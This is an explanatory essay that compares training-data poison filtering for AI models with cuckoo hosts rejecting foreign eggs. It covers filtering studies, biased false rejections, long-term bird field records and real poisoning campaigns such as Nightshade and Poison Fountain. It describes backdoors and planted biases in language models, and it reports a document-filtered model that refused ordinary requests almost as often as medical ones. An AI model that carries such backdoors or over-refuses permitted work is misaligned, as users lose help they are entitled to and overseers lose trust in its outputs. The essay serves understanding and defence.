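Every combination removed at least 59% of the model's advantage over guessing on the dangerous questions. The general score fell by half a point in one case and rose in the other three. The rises probably mean little, since nearly all of the gain in the two largest came from a single test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. The pattern on MMLU is more plausible, with both models that had only a blocklist in the final stage losing about 1.7 points, while the two with a classifier there lost 0.1 and 1.0. False rejections may do more harm in the final stage because it contains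 a higher proportion of academic text.

Anthropic tried something similar with knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document with a small classifier and removed those above a threshold. They plot results for several thresholds but give exact figures only for 0.939, and they don't report what share of documents it removed. At that threshold, accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would again give 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Its scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science did not drop significantly. When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was ordinary chemistry and biology.

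The work at Anthropic also shows that a classifier's test results may not predict its effect on a model. On a test set of documents written by a language model, the small classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, and one based on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96. Yet when Chen and colleagues added the larger classifier as a second check on real training data, the filtered model answered dangerous questions slightly better than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

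For someone filtering poison, the most useful of these results may be that the false rejections in *Deep Ignorance* did barely measurable damage to general ability. The blocklist's false rejection rate of 7.5% is close to that of several poison filters. But the experiments give an optimistic picture in one respect, because both teams trained the filtered and unfiltered models on equal amounts of text. Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool, while O'Brien and colleagues repeated some documents. The comparisons therefore show the effect of changing the mixture of documents, but leave out most of the effect of having less text.

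### Cutting out passages instead of documents

A host has to throw out a whole egg, but a filter operator can remove part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether this reduces the loss of good data. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it from a model while preserving the model's knowledge of biology. One filter discarded whole documents that a classifier considered medical. The other acted only on the medical tokens, either hiding them from the model or leaving them visible without training the model to predict them.

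To compare the two filters, they varied each filter's strictness to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter reduced biology ability less. The advantage came from removing smaller units of text rather than from better classification, since the document classifier had the higher F1 score (0.94 against 0.89).

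The difference grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data with the medical tokens removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token filter slightly reduced the larger model's scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

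Document filtering also made it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse, a side effect that ordinary tests of knowledge would not detect. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models learned the distinction roughly as well as the unfiltered model, or better when the medical tokens had been hidden.

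Removing only the suspicious passages from a document could help with some kinds of poison. For example, a filter that removed only the planted comments from Graf and colleagues' pages would keep the articles above them. This approach would not help when the whole document is forged, or with subliminal learning, in which no particular passage looks suspicious.

### Why discarding text can improve a model

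Quality filters reject far more text than the filters above, and models usually benefit. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studies a common method, which trains a classifier to separate a trusted set of good text from ordinary web text and then keeps the highest-scoring pages. Models trained on the selected pages reliably do better on standard tests. The paper finds that this improvement comes largely from avoiding the worst pages, rather than from the selected pages' resemblance to the good text. With enough text, some models trained on the selected web pages did better than models trained on the trusted set.

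How much text is enough depends on how quickly extra documents lose their value. Suppose that the part of a model's error that more data could remove is proportional to

D^(−0.3)

where D is the number of clean documents and the exponent is only illustrative. Discarding documents at random, without replacing them, then has these effects:

| Documents discarded | Increase in removable error |
|---|---|
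| 1% | 0.3% |
| 8.4% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 100% |

Losing the first few per cent of good data does little harm, because the model can learn most of the same things from the remaining documents. Further losses do increasing harm. A quality filter can discard half the data and still improve the model if the remaining documents are enough better on average, but each further cut makes this harder.

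*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports results that seem to show this limit. It compares filters for multilingual text by training one-billion-parameter models. In the final comparison, the best filter kept 56% of the data, and filters that kept only 10–20% did worse whichever classifier they used. One Arabic filter did worse than no filtering. Its classifier was trained on instructions and answers added to cover more languages, which may have been a poor guide to educational value in Arabic.

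Olmo 3's developers kept under 4% of their web documents, which seems to contradict this, but much of the rest was spam or duplicates, and they still had billions of documents left. A developer with more text than it can train on can be very selective, because it can replace any good document it rejects. When a language has little text online, each good document rejected by mistake either shrinks the training set or means training on the remaining text more times.

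Quality filtering helps because the documents it removes are worse than average. Poison filtering lacks this benefit because the clean documents it removes by mistake need not be worse than average. If the poisoner imitates well-written articles, the clean documents most likely to be removed are well-written articles too. Both kinds of filtering also leave less data to train on, but at the false-rejection rates of most poison filters, the harm from this should be small, at least on average.

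### When the rejected text was useful

Subject and quality filters can do harm even when they reject exactly what their operators intended. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with toxic text, which developers routinely remove. They trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so the toxic posts did not displace any of it.

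As expected, adding toxic posts at first made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to suppress. The researchers suppressed it with steering, which finds the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the model away from them as it writes. The best results came with 10% toxic data. In the table below, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better for both.

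| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Strong steering did more damage to the model that had seen toxic text, so comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates its advantage. The toxic text still helped in a fairer comparison, between models with similar losses. With medium steering, the model trained on toxic data had a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model needed strong steering to get down to 19.8, at a loss of 2.88.

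Li and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxicity forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which a developer can then suppress without disturbing much else. They found a similar benefit with preference training, after which toxicity was 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10% toxic data. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller, 39.3 against 37.6.

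Adding moderate amounts of toxic data also improved the models' general knowledge, but it increased the total amount of training text, which may explain some of the improvement. The experiments covered only one small model and one forum, too little to support Li and colleagues' claim that they have definitively answered whether developers should filter out toxic text. They do show that a developer cannot assume a document is worthless just because nobody would want the model to imitate it.

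*Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with these results, because removing unwanted text worked well there. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A model can learn a technical fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning the fact. It can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost anywhere, and it may need examples to recognise what to avoid. They tested this on two existing 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour.

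A backdoor is closer to knowledge in this respect, because ordinary text doesn't contain the link between its trigger and the response. Removing the poisoned documents should therefore prevent the backdoor without depriving the model of anything useful. A planted bias about a company is less clear-cut, because genuine documents also express opinions about it.

### Who loses most

A filter's false-rejection rate can be much higher for one group of writers than for the dataset as a whole. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They used a classifier that estimates from a document's wording how likely it is to be in this variety.

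One of the collections was C4, whose developers removed pages containing any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. C4 also exists in a version without this blocklist, so the two can be compared:

| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 7.6% |
| Classified as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37.2% |

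The blocklist removed these documents at about five times the overall rate. But they make up so little of C4 that keeping all of them would have lowered the overall rate by only about 0.04 percentage points. Anyone who checked only the overall rate would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The 37% is uncertain because the classifier makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample, they found recognisable features of African American Language in only 23–45% of the documents, depending on the classifier's confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some removals were also justified, since the blocklist reduced the share of documents that the speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped.

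The problem extends beyond word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web documents in African American Language and in mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. These averages don't show what share of documents each filter would remove, and the African American Language documents were about a third shorter, which could explain some of the difference in scores. But the share of documents in African American Language also falls from about 0.03% in FineWeb, a general web collection, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the version selected for educational content.

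Filters also differ in which groups of people they remove text about. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched samples of about 103,000 web pages for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial, then applied seven filters. The table gives the percentage of text mentioning each group that four of the filters removed.

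| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, the word list and the profanity classifier removed proportionally more text about women, while the two quality filters removed proportionally more text about men. Their conclusion that filtering affects women most therefore holds only for the first two. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. On these figures, their share would fall to about 21.2% after the word list but rise to about 24.7% after the Reddit-based quality filter. The direction of the bias depends on the filter, so a developer has to measure it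 for each one.

Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not mention a strategy for removing harmful content. The false-rejection rates above therefore come from public datasets and research filters, and the rates in leading companies' pipelines could be quite different.

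None of these studies tested poison filters, but a filter that treats unusual text as suspicious would have the same weakness. Text can be unusual for innocent reasons, such as an unfamiliar dialect or an obscure subject. The losses from a strict filter fall on people who had no say in it, whereas in a host population they fall mostly on the birds that lay the most variable eggs.

### What an average conceals

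The value of one more document depends on how many others cover the same subject. Suppose the error formula above applies separately to each subject, with D as the number of documents on that subject. If a filter wrongly removes 90 documents from a subject with 100,000, the removable error for that subject rises by about 0.03%. If it removes 90 from a subject with only 100, the removable error doubles. The filter's overall false-rejection rate is the same in both cases.

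Standard tests would probably not reveal the difference. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. If filtering reduced the model to guessing on one subject, its score there might fall from 45% to 25%, but the overall score would drop by only 0.35 points if each subject counted equally. Their four filtered models differed from one another by up to 1.7 points, so a 0.35-point loss would be easy to dismiss as chance. Many subjects are also too obscure to appear in the test.

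It also matters whether a filter's mistakes are independent. Suppose five documents contain a particular fact and the false-rejection rate is 8%. If the filter makes its mistakes at random, the chance that it removes all five is 0.08⁵, or about three in a million. But filters respond to features of the text, and documents about the same topic share features. If the fact is about a rare virus, and the blocklist includes two terms that every account of the virus must use, the filter will remove all five documents, though its overall false-rejection rate could still be 8%.

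The main reason to be cautious about applying the reassuring results of *Deep Ignorance* to poison is that a poison filter's mistakes may be concentrated in one kind of good data. Mistakes spread evenly would do very little harm to a large model, but a filter designed for a known attack flags text that shares features with that attack. If the poisoner has planted praise for a company, the filter may discard genuine reviews of it, and if the trigger is a phrase in a minor language, the filter may discard much of the available text in that language.

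A filter operator can limit such losses by checking which subjects the rejected documents come from. For one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed from the final stage of training with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the proportion of scientific text about the same, and that model had the highest general score of the five.

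## Host defences observed over decades and across species

If rejecting eggs makes hosts lose some of their own, they should reject less often when cuckoos become rare and more often when cuckoos become common. Ornithologists have followed a few populations long enough to see both changes. They have also compared species with long and short histories of parasitism to find out whether hosts that accept foreign eggs are lagging behind their parasites or already at equilibrium.

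### Reed warblers at Wicken Fen

Cuckoos parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen in 1985 but only 2–6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, Davies reports, the share of nests where the warblers rejected a non-mimetic model egg fell from 75% to 25%. Thorogood and Davies extended the record to 2012:

| Period | Nests parasitised | Non-mimetic eggs rejected | Mimetic eggs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
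| 1985–1986 | 22% in 1985, 9% in 1986 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| 1997 | 2–6% in 1995–1997 | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) |
| 2012 | 1% | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |

The reported fall in rejection, from 61% to 11%, doesn't match these counts and may come from a fitted trend line. Nearly all of the fall happened before 1997, and the small drop after that could be chance. Parasitism has stayed low since, at about 2% of nests, according to *Neighborhood watch and more* (2016), a summary of later work at the site.

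The share of warbler pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo fell from 96% to less than half. They mobbed model jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive. Cuckoo numbers fell by 56% across England between 1994 and 2008, probably because of food shortages or conditions on migration and in Africa. Parasitism at Wicken Fen therefore fell for reasons unrelated to the warblers' defences, and their rejection rate fell afterwards.

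Genetic change could hardly have happened so fast. Davies and two colleagues concluded this in 1998 using the genetic model of Takasu and colleagues, and a rougher calculation gives the same answer. If each bird were born a rejecter or an accepter, a fall from 75% rejecters to 25% would cut the ratio of rejecters to accepters ninefold. For that to happen in 12 years, rejecters would have to leave about 17% fewer descendants than accepters every year. By Davies's figures, a rejecter loses only 9% of its eggs (3.64 against 4) even when there are no cuckoos. At that rate the change would take about 23 years, and longer if some adults survived from one year to the next.

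Alternatively, warblers may adjust to the risk they perceive. Thorogood and Davies found that pairs were more likely to reject a non-mimetic egg if they were laying when cuckoos were parasitising many nests. Rejection varied as much within a single year as over the three decades. In 1985–1986 alone, however, the pattern was weak enough that it could have been chance. Across other European populations of reed warblers, rejection increased with parasitism at almost the same rate as at Wicken Fen.

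Most reed warblers breed for only one or two summers, so few can have lived through much of the decline. Each new generation probably met fewer cuckoos and had less reason to start rejecting eggs. Warblers also learn from one another. In Davies and Welbergen's *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, those that watched neighbours mob a cuckoo became more likely to mob one themselves. With few cuckoos, warblers have fewer chances to learn this way, which may be why a model cuckoo at the nest no longer made them reject more eggs in 1997 and 2012.

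### Magpies facing more cuckoos

In southern Spain, the change went the other way. The great spotted cuckoo lays in magpies' nests, and its chick hatches several days before the magpies' own and takes most of the food. The cuckoo seems to have reached the Guadix plateau only recently; none of the local hunters recognised one that was shot there in 1962.

Davies reports that parasitism of these magpies rose from 40% to 60% of nests and rejection by 28% in nine years. The original study, Soler, Soler and colleagues (1994), in *Micro-evolutionary change in host response to a brood parasite*, shows that the increase was 28 percentage points and applied only to eggs that looked nothing like a magpie's:

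| Egg | Earlier rejection rate | Later rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quail egg painted red | 61% (1983–1984) | 89% (1993) |
| Model of a cuckoo egg | 14% (1989) | 33% (1993) |
| Real cuckoo egg | 0% (1982–1990) | 10% (1992) |

The magpies were getting better at rejecting eggs they would seldom meet, but they still accepted most real cuckoo eggs. The samples were also small, with 11 to 31 nests for each figure on the painted and model eggs. The rise in rejection of real eggs does not seem to have continued. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation*, a later study on the same plateau, reports a rejection rate of about 5% for real cuckoo eggs, although *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports that cuckoos parasitised 56.8% of nests in 2008–2012.

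Soler and colleagues doubted that the magpies were just responding to the number of cuckoos around them. Observers saw about one cuckoo an hour at Guadix and 0.2 at Santa Fe, where cuckoos had probably been present for much longer. Yet magpies at Santa Fe had rejected a third of real cuckoo eggs when those at Guadix rejected none. This suggests that a longer history of parasitism matters, but it doesn't explain the increase at Guadix. Soler and colleagues left open whether that increase was evolution or a flexible response.

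Individual magpies can change how they respond to parasitic eggs. *Cuckoo hosts shift from accepting to rejecting parasitic eggs across their lifetime* (2014) followed females over several years. Some always accepted model eggs, some always rejected them, and others switched from accepting to rejecting, but none switched back. A population's rejection rate could therefore rise without genetic change if more females switched or the average female were older.

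Azure-winged magpies in Japan responded even faster. Within about 20 years of their first exposure to common cuckoos, they went from rejecting no cuckoo eggs to rejecting 30–60%. They may already have had the ability. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* reports that azure-winged magpies rejected 90.3% of foreign eggs at a site with no known parasitism. It also describes a proposal that the Japanese birds had inherited an older defence and only had to start using it. If so, a host that seems new to parasitism may have ancestors that were parasitised long ago.

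### Where field records can mislead

The magpie study set off a dispute about how to compare populations. Zúñiga and Redondo argued in 1992 that parasitism and rejection in the two areas did not fit the history that Soler's group had proposed. But they had compared nests at Guadix in 1982–1984 with nests elsewhere in 1985 and 1989–1991. Soler and colleagues showed that parasitism varied between plots and that the differences between plots changed from year to year, so such a comparison cannot separate the effects of place and time. Model eggs avoid two other problems. Records of real cuckoo eggs miss those that hosts reject early, and the rejection rate can change simply because the cuckoos' eggs come to match the hosts' eggs better or worse.

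Seven years of records may be too few to show whether a host species' rejection rate changes with parasitism. Øien, Moksnes and colleagues (1999), in *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism*, monitored four species of warbler in the Czech Republic from 1992 to 1998. They found no significant link between a year's level of parasitism and its rejection rate in any one species, and a link appeared only when they pooled all four.

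Cause and effect can also run both ways, since a host might have few parasites because it is good at rejecting them. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish such a host from one that never had many. Wicken Fen is unusually informative because researchers know that the cuckoos declined for reasons other than host rejection.

Moving birds between sites could separate inheritance from experience. In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, Lindholm reports moving 35 reed warblers from Wicken Fen to Llangorse Lake, a Welsh site without parasitism. Only five were found again. Two of them, both males, nested with local females, and both pairs accepted a model egg, as expected if the defence is flexible. Two nests are too few to be conclusive, particularly as the females were local.

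### What hosts keep after parasitism ends

The warblers at Llangorse Lake could still recognise a foreign egg. Some hammered at a hard model egg up to 100 times in half an hour and then incubated it anyway. At Wicken Fen, birds that pecked at a model egg went on to reject it. When Lindholm painted one of the birds' own eggs brown, which gave them an odd egg they could easily break, the two populations rejected it at similar rates. The Llangorse birds seem to have been less willing to work to remove an egg that was unlikely to be a cuckoo's.

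A Chinese songbird, the plain prinia, shows the same separation between recognising and acting. Common cuckoos parasitise it on the mainland but do not breed on Taiwan. In Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations*, both populations received eggs of a related species, while the figures for model eggs come from an earlier study:

| Egg | Rejected on the mainland | Rejected on Taiwan |
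|---|---|---|
| Real egg of a related species | 71% | 71% |
| White model egg | 64% | 5% |

The model eggs were solid and about 40% heavier than the prinias' own. The Taiwanese birds rejected 77% of real white eggs of about the same size, so they could evidently recognise a plain white egg. Yang and colleagues conclude that the birds lacked the motivation to remove an egg that was hard to lift.

A filter operator can copy this arrangement deliberately. If poisoning becomes rare, the operator can keep a detector ready but relax its threshold, which avoids most false rejections. But somebody still has to notice when the attacks return, and a poisoner may give no warning like the sight of a cuckoo near a warbler's nest.

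A host's eggs can change in appearance while its ability to recognise foreign eggs stays the same. In *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014) studied the red-billed leiothrix, a songbird that people had introduced about 100 years earlier to Hawaii, where there are no cuckoos. Excluding one deserted nest in each place, all 17 pairs in Hawaii and all 19 in China rejected a white model egg. But the researchers counted an egg as rejected even if a bird had only pecked it, and birds at Llangorse Lake often pecked eggs without going on to reject them, so the result is better evidence that the leiothrix recognises foreign eggs than that it acts against them.

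On several measures of colour, eggs in Hawaii varied less between females than eggs in China, and more within a clutch. Both changes would make a cuckoo's egg harder to pick out. The comparison covers only one site in each country, and nobody has recorded cuckoos parasitising the leiothrix in southern China, although several cuckoo species live there. Village weaverbirds provide some support, because clutches had become less uniform in two populations introduced to islands without egg-mimicking parasites. Eggs had become significantly more alike between females in the population introduced about 200 years ago, but not in the one introduced about 100 years ago. The weavers could still recognise foreign eggs, but they rejected fewer because the eggs were harder to tell from their own.

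These cases matter to the debate between lag and equilibrium. Rothstein found that some birds whose ancestors were probably hosts still reject almost every non-mimetic egg, although nothing parasitises them now. If rejection harmed them much, they should have stopped. For such species, the losses from rejection look too small to explain why other hosts accept obviously foreign eggs. Reed warblers reject less when the risk of parasitism falls, which suggests that their losses are larger.

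### Accepters among cuckoo and cowbird hosts

Davies compiled experiments that tested 109 host species with eggs unlike their own. Accepters here are species that rejected fewer than 25% of these eggs, and rejecters are species that rejected more than 75%.

| | Cuckoo hosts | Cowbird hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepters | 15 of 58 (26%) | 27 of 51 (53%) |
| Intermediate | 17 of 58 (29%) | 5 of 51 (10%) |
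| Rejecters | 26 of 58 (45%) | 19 of 51 (37%) |

The experimenters used different eggs, and a single figure for each species doesn't show how its populations differ. Still, among the 17 species that Øien and colleagues compared, those that rejected eggs often in one region usually did so in another.

Both explanations can account for the table. If lag is the cause, more cowbird hosts accept parasitic eggs because many met cowbirds only recently, and few hosts are intermediate because cowbirds parasitise them heavily, so rejection spreads quickly once it appears. If the hosts are at equilibrium, Takasu's model of a parasite with many hosts predicts the same split into accepters and rejecters. We need evidence about how long each host has been exposed to cowbirds to choose between the two.

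### The best case for lag

Rothstein argued that many hosts that accept cowbird eggs would clearly do better to reject them, since the eggs look unlike their own and a cowbird chick does the hosts great harm. The dunnock is a similar puzzle among cuckoo hosts. It accepts any egg, even though cuckoos in Britain parasitise it about as often as they parasitise species that reject foreign eggs.

The most persuasive evidence of evolutionary lag comes from Hosoi and Rothstein (2000). *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism* covers 60 populations of 35 species. Cowbirds prefer open country, so birds of grassland and scrub have lived with them for a long time, while forest birds have met them in large numbers only since people broke up the forests. The long-standing hosts deserted parasitised nests more often than the recent ones. Among long-standing hosts, the species that parasitism harmed most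 deserted most often, but recent hosts showed no such pattern. Evolutionary lag would produce this difference, because only the long-standing hosts have had time to adapt to the harm.

This result concerns nest desertion, which is not the same as egg recognition, although Davies describes the result as stronger rejection. Hosoi and Rothstein think that few if any hosts desert because of the cowbird's egg, and that those that desert may be reacting to the adult cowbird. The study is therefore good evidence that defences take time to evolve, but it provides little evidence of how long egg recognition takes to evolve.

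The prothonotary warbler, a North American songbird, may be a recent host of cowbirds. In *Experiments and observations of prothonotary warblers*, the birds deserted only about 6% of 560 nests that cowbirds parasitised during laying. They deserted 56% of 151 nests parasitised before they had laid an egg, but they deserted just as readily when researchers put in a warbler egg or a die, so they were apparently reacting to any object in an empty nest. A shortage of nest sites could make accepting a cowbird egg the better choice, but it did not explain the warblers' acceptance.

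### The best case for equilibrium

Lotem found evidence that young great reed warblers must learn their own eggs before they can safely reject others, which is one reason a host population might never reject every foreign egg. Michael and Lesley Brooker found a different reason in Australia, where splendid fairy-wrens accept cuckoo eggs. The breeding season there can last five months. Pairs that raise a first brood are less likely to breed again that year, because their young stay on the territory, which can hold only so many birds. A pair that loses its first brood to a cuckoo has time to breed again, and can raise as many young over the season as a pair that escaped parasitism. Davies accepts that this makes parasitism less harmful, but points out that the wrens would still save weeks of work by rejecting the egg.

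The mafia hypothesis, which Zahavi proposed in 1979, gives another reason for hosts to accept a parasite's egg, which is that the parasite retaliates if they reject it. Davies doubts that this could work for the common cuckoo, since a warbler that accepts its egg raises none of its own young and might as well desert and try elsewhere. Retaliation is more plausible where hosts can raise some of their own young beside the parasite's, and experiments on the Spanish magpies give it some support. But magpie nestlings rarely fledge from parasitised nests near Guadix, so even there acceptance may save few of the host's young.

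Some cowbird hosts also have bills too small to remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they can only accept it or abandon the nest. If good nest sites are scarce or the season is nearly over, raising a few young beside a cowbird may be better than starting again.

Davies concluded that some systems in nature are at equilibrium and others are arms races still in progress. The strongest evidence for each comes from different birds, so neither set of cases refutes the other. Reed warblers reject eggs less often when cuckoos become rare, which fits the idea that rejection can also harm the host, while recent cowbird hosts show no sign of having adapted to the harm they suffer. Davies suggested testing the importance of evolutionary lag with the common cuckoo's host-specific lines. If lag is important, the youngest lines, which should differ least genetically from the others, should have the poorest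 mimicry and the least discriminating hosts.

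## Poisoning and filtering outside the laboratory

Nobody outside an AI company can check its training data for poison the way ornithologists at Wicken Fen could look into nests and count the cuckoo eggs. Most of what outsiders know about real poisoning comes from people who announce that they are doing it, reporters who expose people who do it secretly, and researchers who measure how easily a stranger could poison the data.

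### Who poisons data, and why

The most popular poisoning tools are Glaze and Nightshade, which the University of Chicago developed for artists. Both slightly alter a picture before its owner posts it online. People barely notice the change, but it misleads image generators trained on the picture. Glaze obscures the artist's style from models trained to copy it. Nightshade attacks a whole concept, so that a model asked for a car might draw a cow. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times by the summer of 2025.

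Artists can ask AI companies not to train on their work, but compliance is voluntary and artists can't check it. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) aims to make ignoring these requests expensive. In tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading image generator at the time, drew for a given concept. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each also damaged its pictures of everything else.

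If a developer detects the altered pictures and discards them, the artist still keeps the work out of the model, which Shan and colleagues count as a success. A cuckoo, by contrast, gains nothing when a host ejects its egg. An artist who only wanted to keep work out of models could therefore openly label the pictures as poisoned, but Nightshade's user guide advises against this because developers would filter them out before they could poison a model.

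Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, has a broader target. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project supplies website owners with faulty code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. An unnamed member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

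SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project draws on research showing that a little poison can do a lot of harm. But the finding that 250 documents are enough concerned a backdoor with a single trigger. Making a model worse at programming in general probably takes far more, because the model also learns from all the working code in its training data. Landymore says it is unclear how many websites will take part and whether companies can easily filter the material out.

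Some of this poison targets only crawlers that break the rules. *Discourse Poison Fountain* describes an unaffiliated add-on for forum software. By default, the add-on lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers which parts of a site to skip, so crawlers that obey it never collect the poison. The closest parallel among birds is the mafia hypothesis, in which the parasite harms only hosts that refuse to cooperate.

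Designers have also taken up data poisoning. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) reports on ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to spoil text that AI companies collect without permission.

### Poisoned training or a planted web page

Other poisoners want to sell something. *治理“AI污染”要防管结合*, a June 2026 commentary in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, described a hidden trade in "AI poisoning". Poisoners mass-produce fake web pages and news stories so that chatbots will repeat them, for example when somebody asks what to buy. China's internet regulator had recently made data poisoning a priority target in a campaign against abuses of AI.

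Governments do similar work. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States, and $1 billion worldwide. Some of the money paid for online articles meant for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to pick up.

Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after the older business of pushing websites up the search rankings. A planted page can influence a chatbot during training or later, when the chatbot searches the web for an answer, and the name covers both.

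| | Poisoned training data | Page read while answering |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | After the next training run | As soon as a search finds the page |
| Amount needed | Enough documents to change the model | Possibly one prominent page |
| Lasts | Until further training removes it | Until the page disappears or drops in the rankings |
| Main defence | Filtering the training data | Judging sources while answering |

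Poisoned training data resembles the cuckoo's egg, which the host has to catch before it hatches, but a poisoned page that a chatbot reads while answering does not. A chatbot that wrongly ignores a good page loses one source for one answer, whereas a training filter's mistake can affect every answer the model gives.

News reports often don't distinguish poisoned training data from false web pages that a model finds through search. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. These summaries draw on pages that the search engine has just found, so the model probably took the story from one of those pages rather than from its training data. One way to check is to ask the same model again with web search turned off. If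 it still repeats the claim, it probably learned it in training. Without such a test, a chatbot that repeats propaganda or an advertisement is weak evidence of poisoned training data.

### Nightshade, LightShed and no reply so far

The contest over artists' pictures is the clearest case outside the laboratory of each side responding to the other, although most of the measurements still come from experiments.

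Shan and colleagues began with a crude attack that gave pictures the wrong captions. A filter that checks whether a caption fits its picture caught 89% of these, while wrongly rejecting 10% of clean pictures. Nightshade keeps the caption accurate and hides the poison in the picture, and the same filter caught only 47%. In signal detection terms, d′ fell from about 2.5 to 1.2. A filter that flagged pictures that were unusually hard for the model to learn did no better. It missed about 159 of every 300 poisoned pictures, more than the attack needed.

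Hönig, Rando and two colleagues showed that adding noise to a picture protected by Glaze and then restoring it could remove much of the protection. They argued that imperfect protection is worse than none. The Glaze team confirmed that the method worked well against version 1 and to some extent against version 2.0, though it often spoiled the picture. The team released version 2.1 to resist the method but rejected the broader argument, pointing out that spam filters and antivirus software are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. Artists could update the tool and treat their pictures again.

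Treating a picture again doesn't protect copies that somebody has already downloaded. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, stress that the protector gets only one chance. A developer can store a picture for years and clean it when better tools appear. Delay therefore works against the artist, whereas it helps a cuckoo, because a warbler has to decide before the egg hatches.

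In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented a much better filter. They made poisoned pictures with the publicly available protection tools and trained a detector on them. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms in the test.

| Filter | Poison | Recall | False-rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption check | Wrong captions | 89% | 10% | 2.5 |
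| Caption check | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Hard-to-learn pictures | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Unusual gradients | Nightshade | Under 32% | 10% | Under 0.8 |
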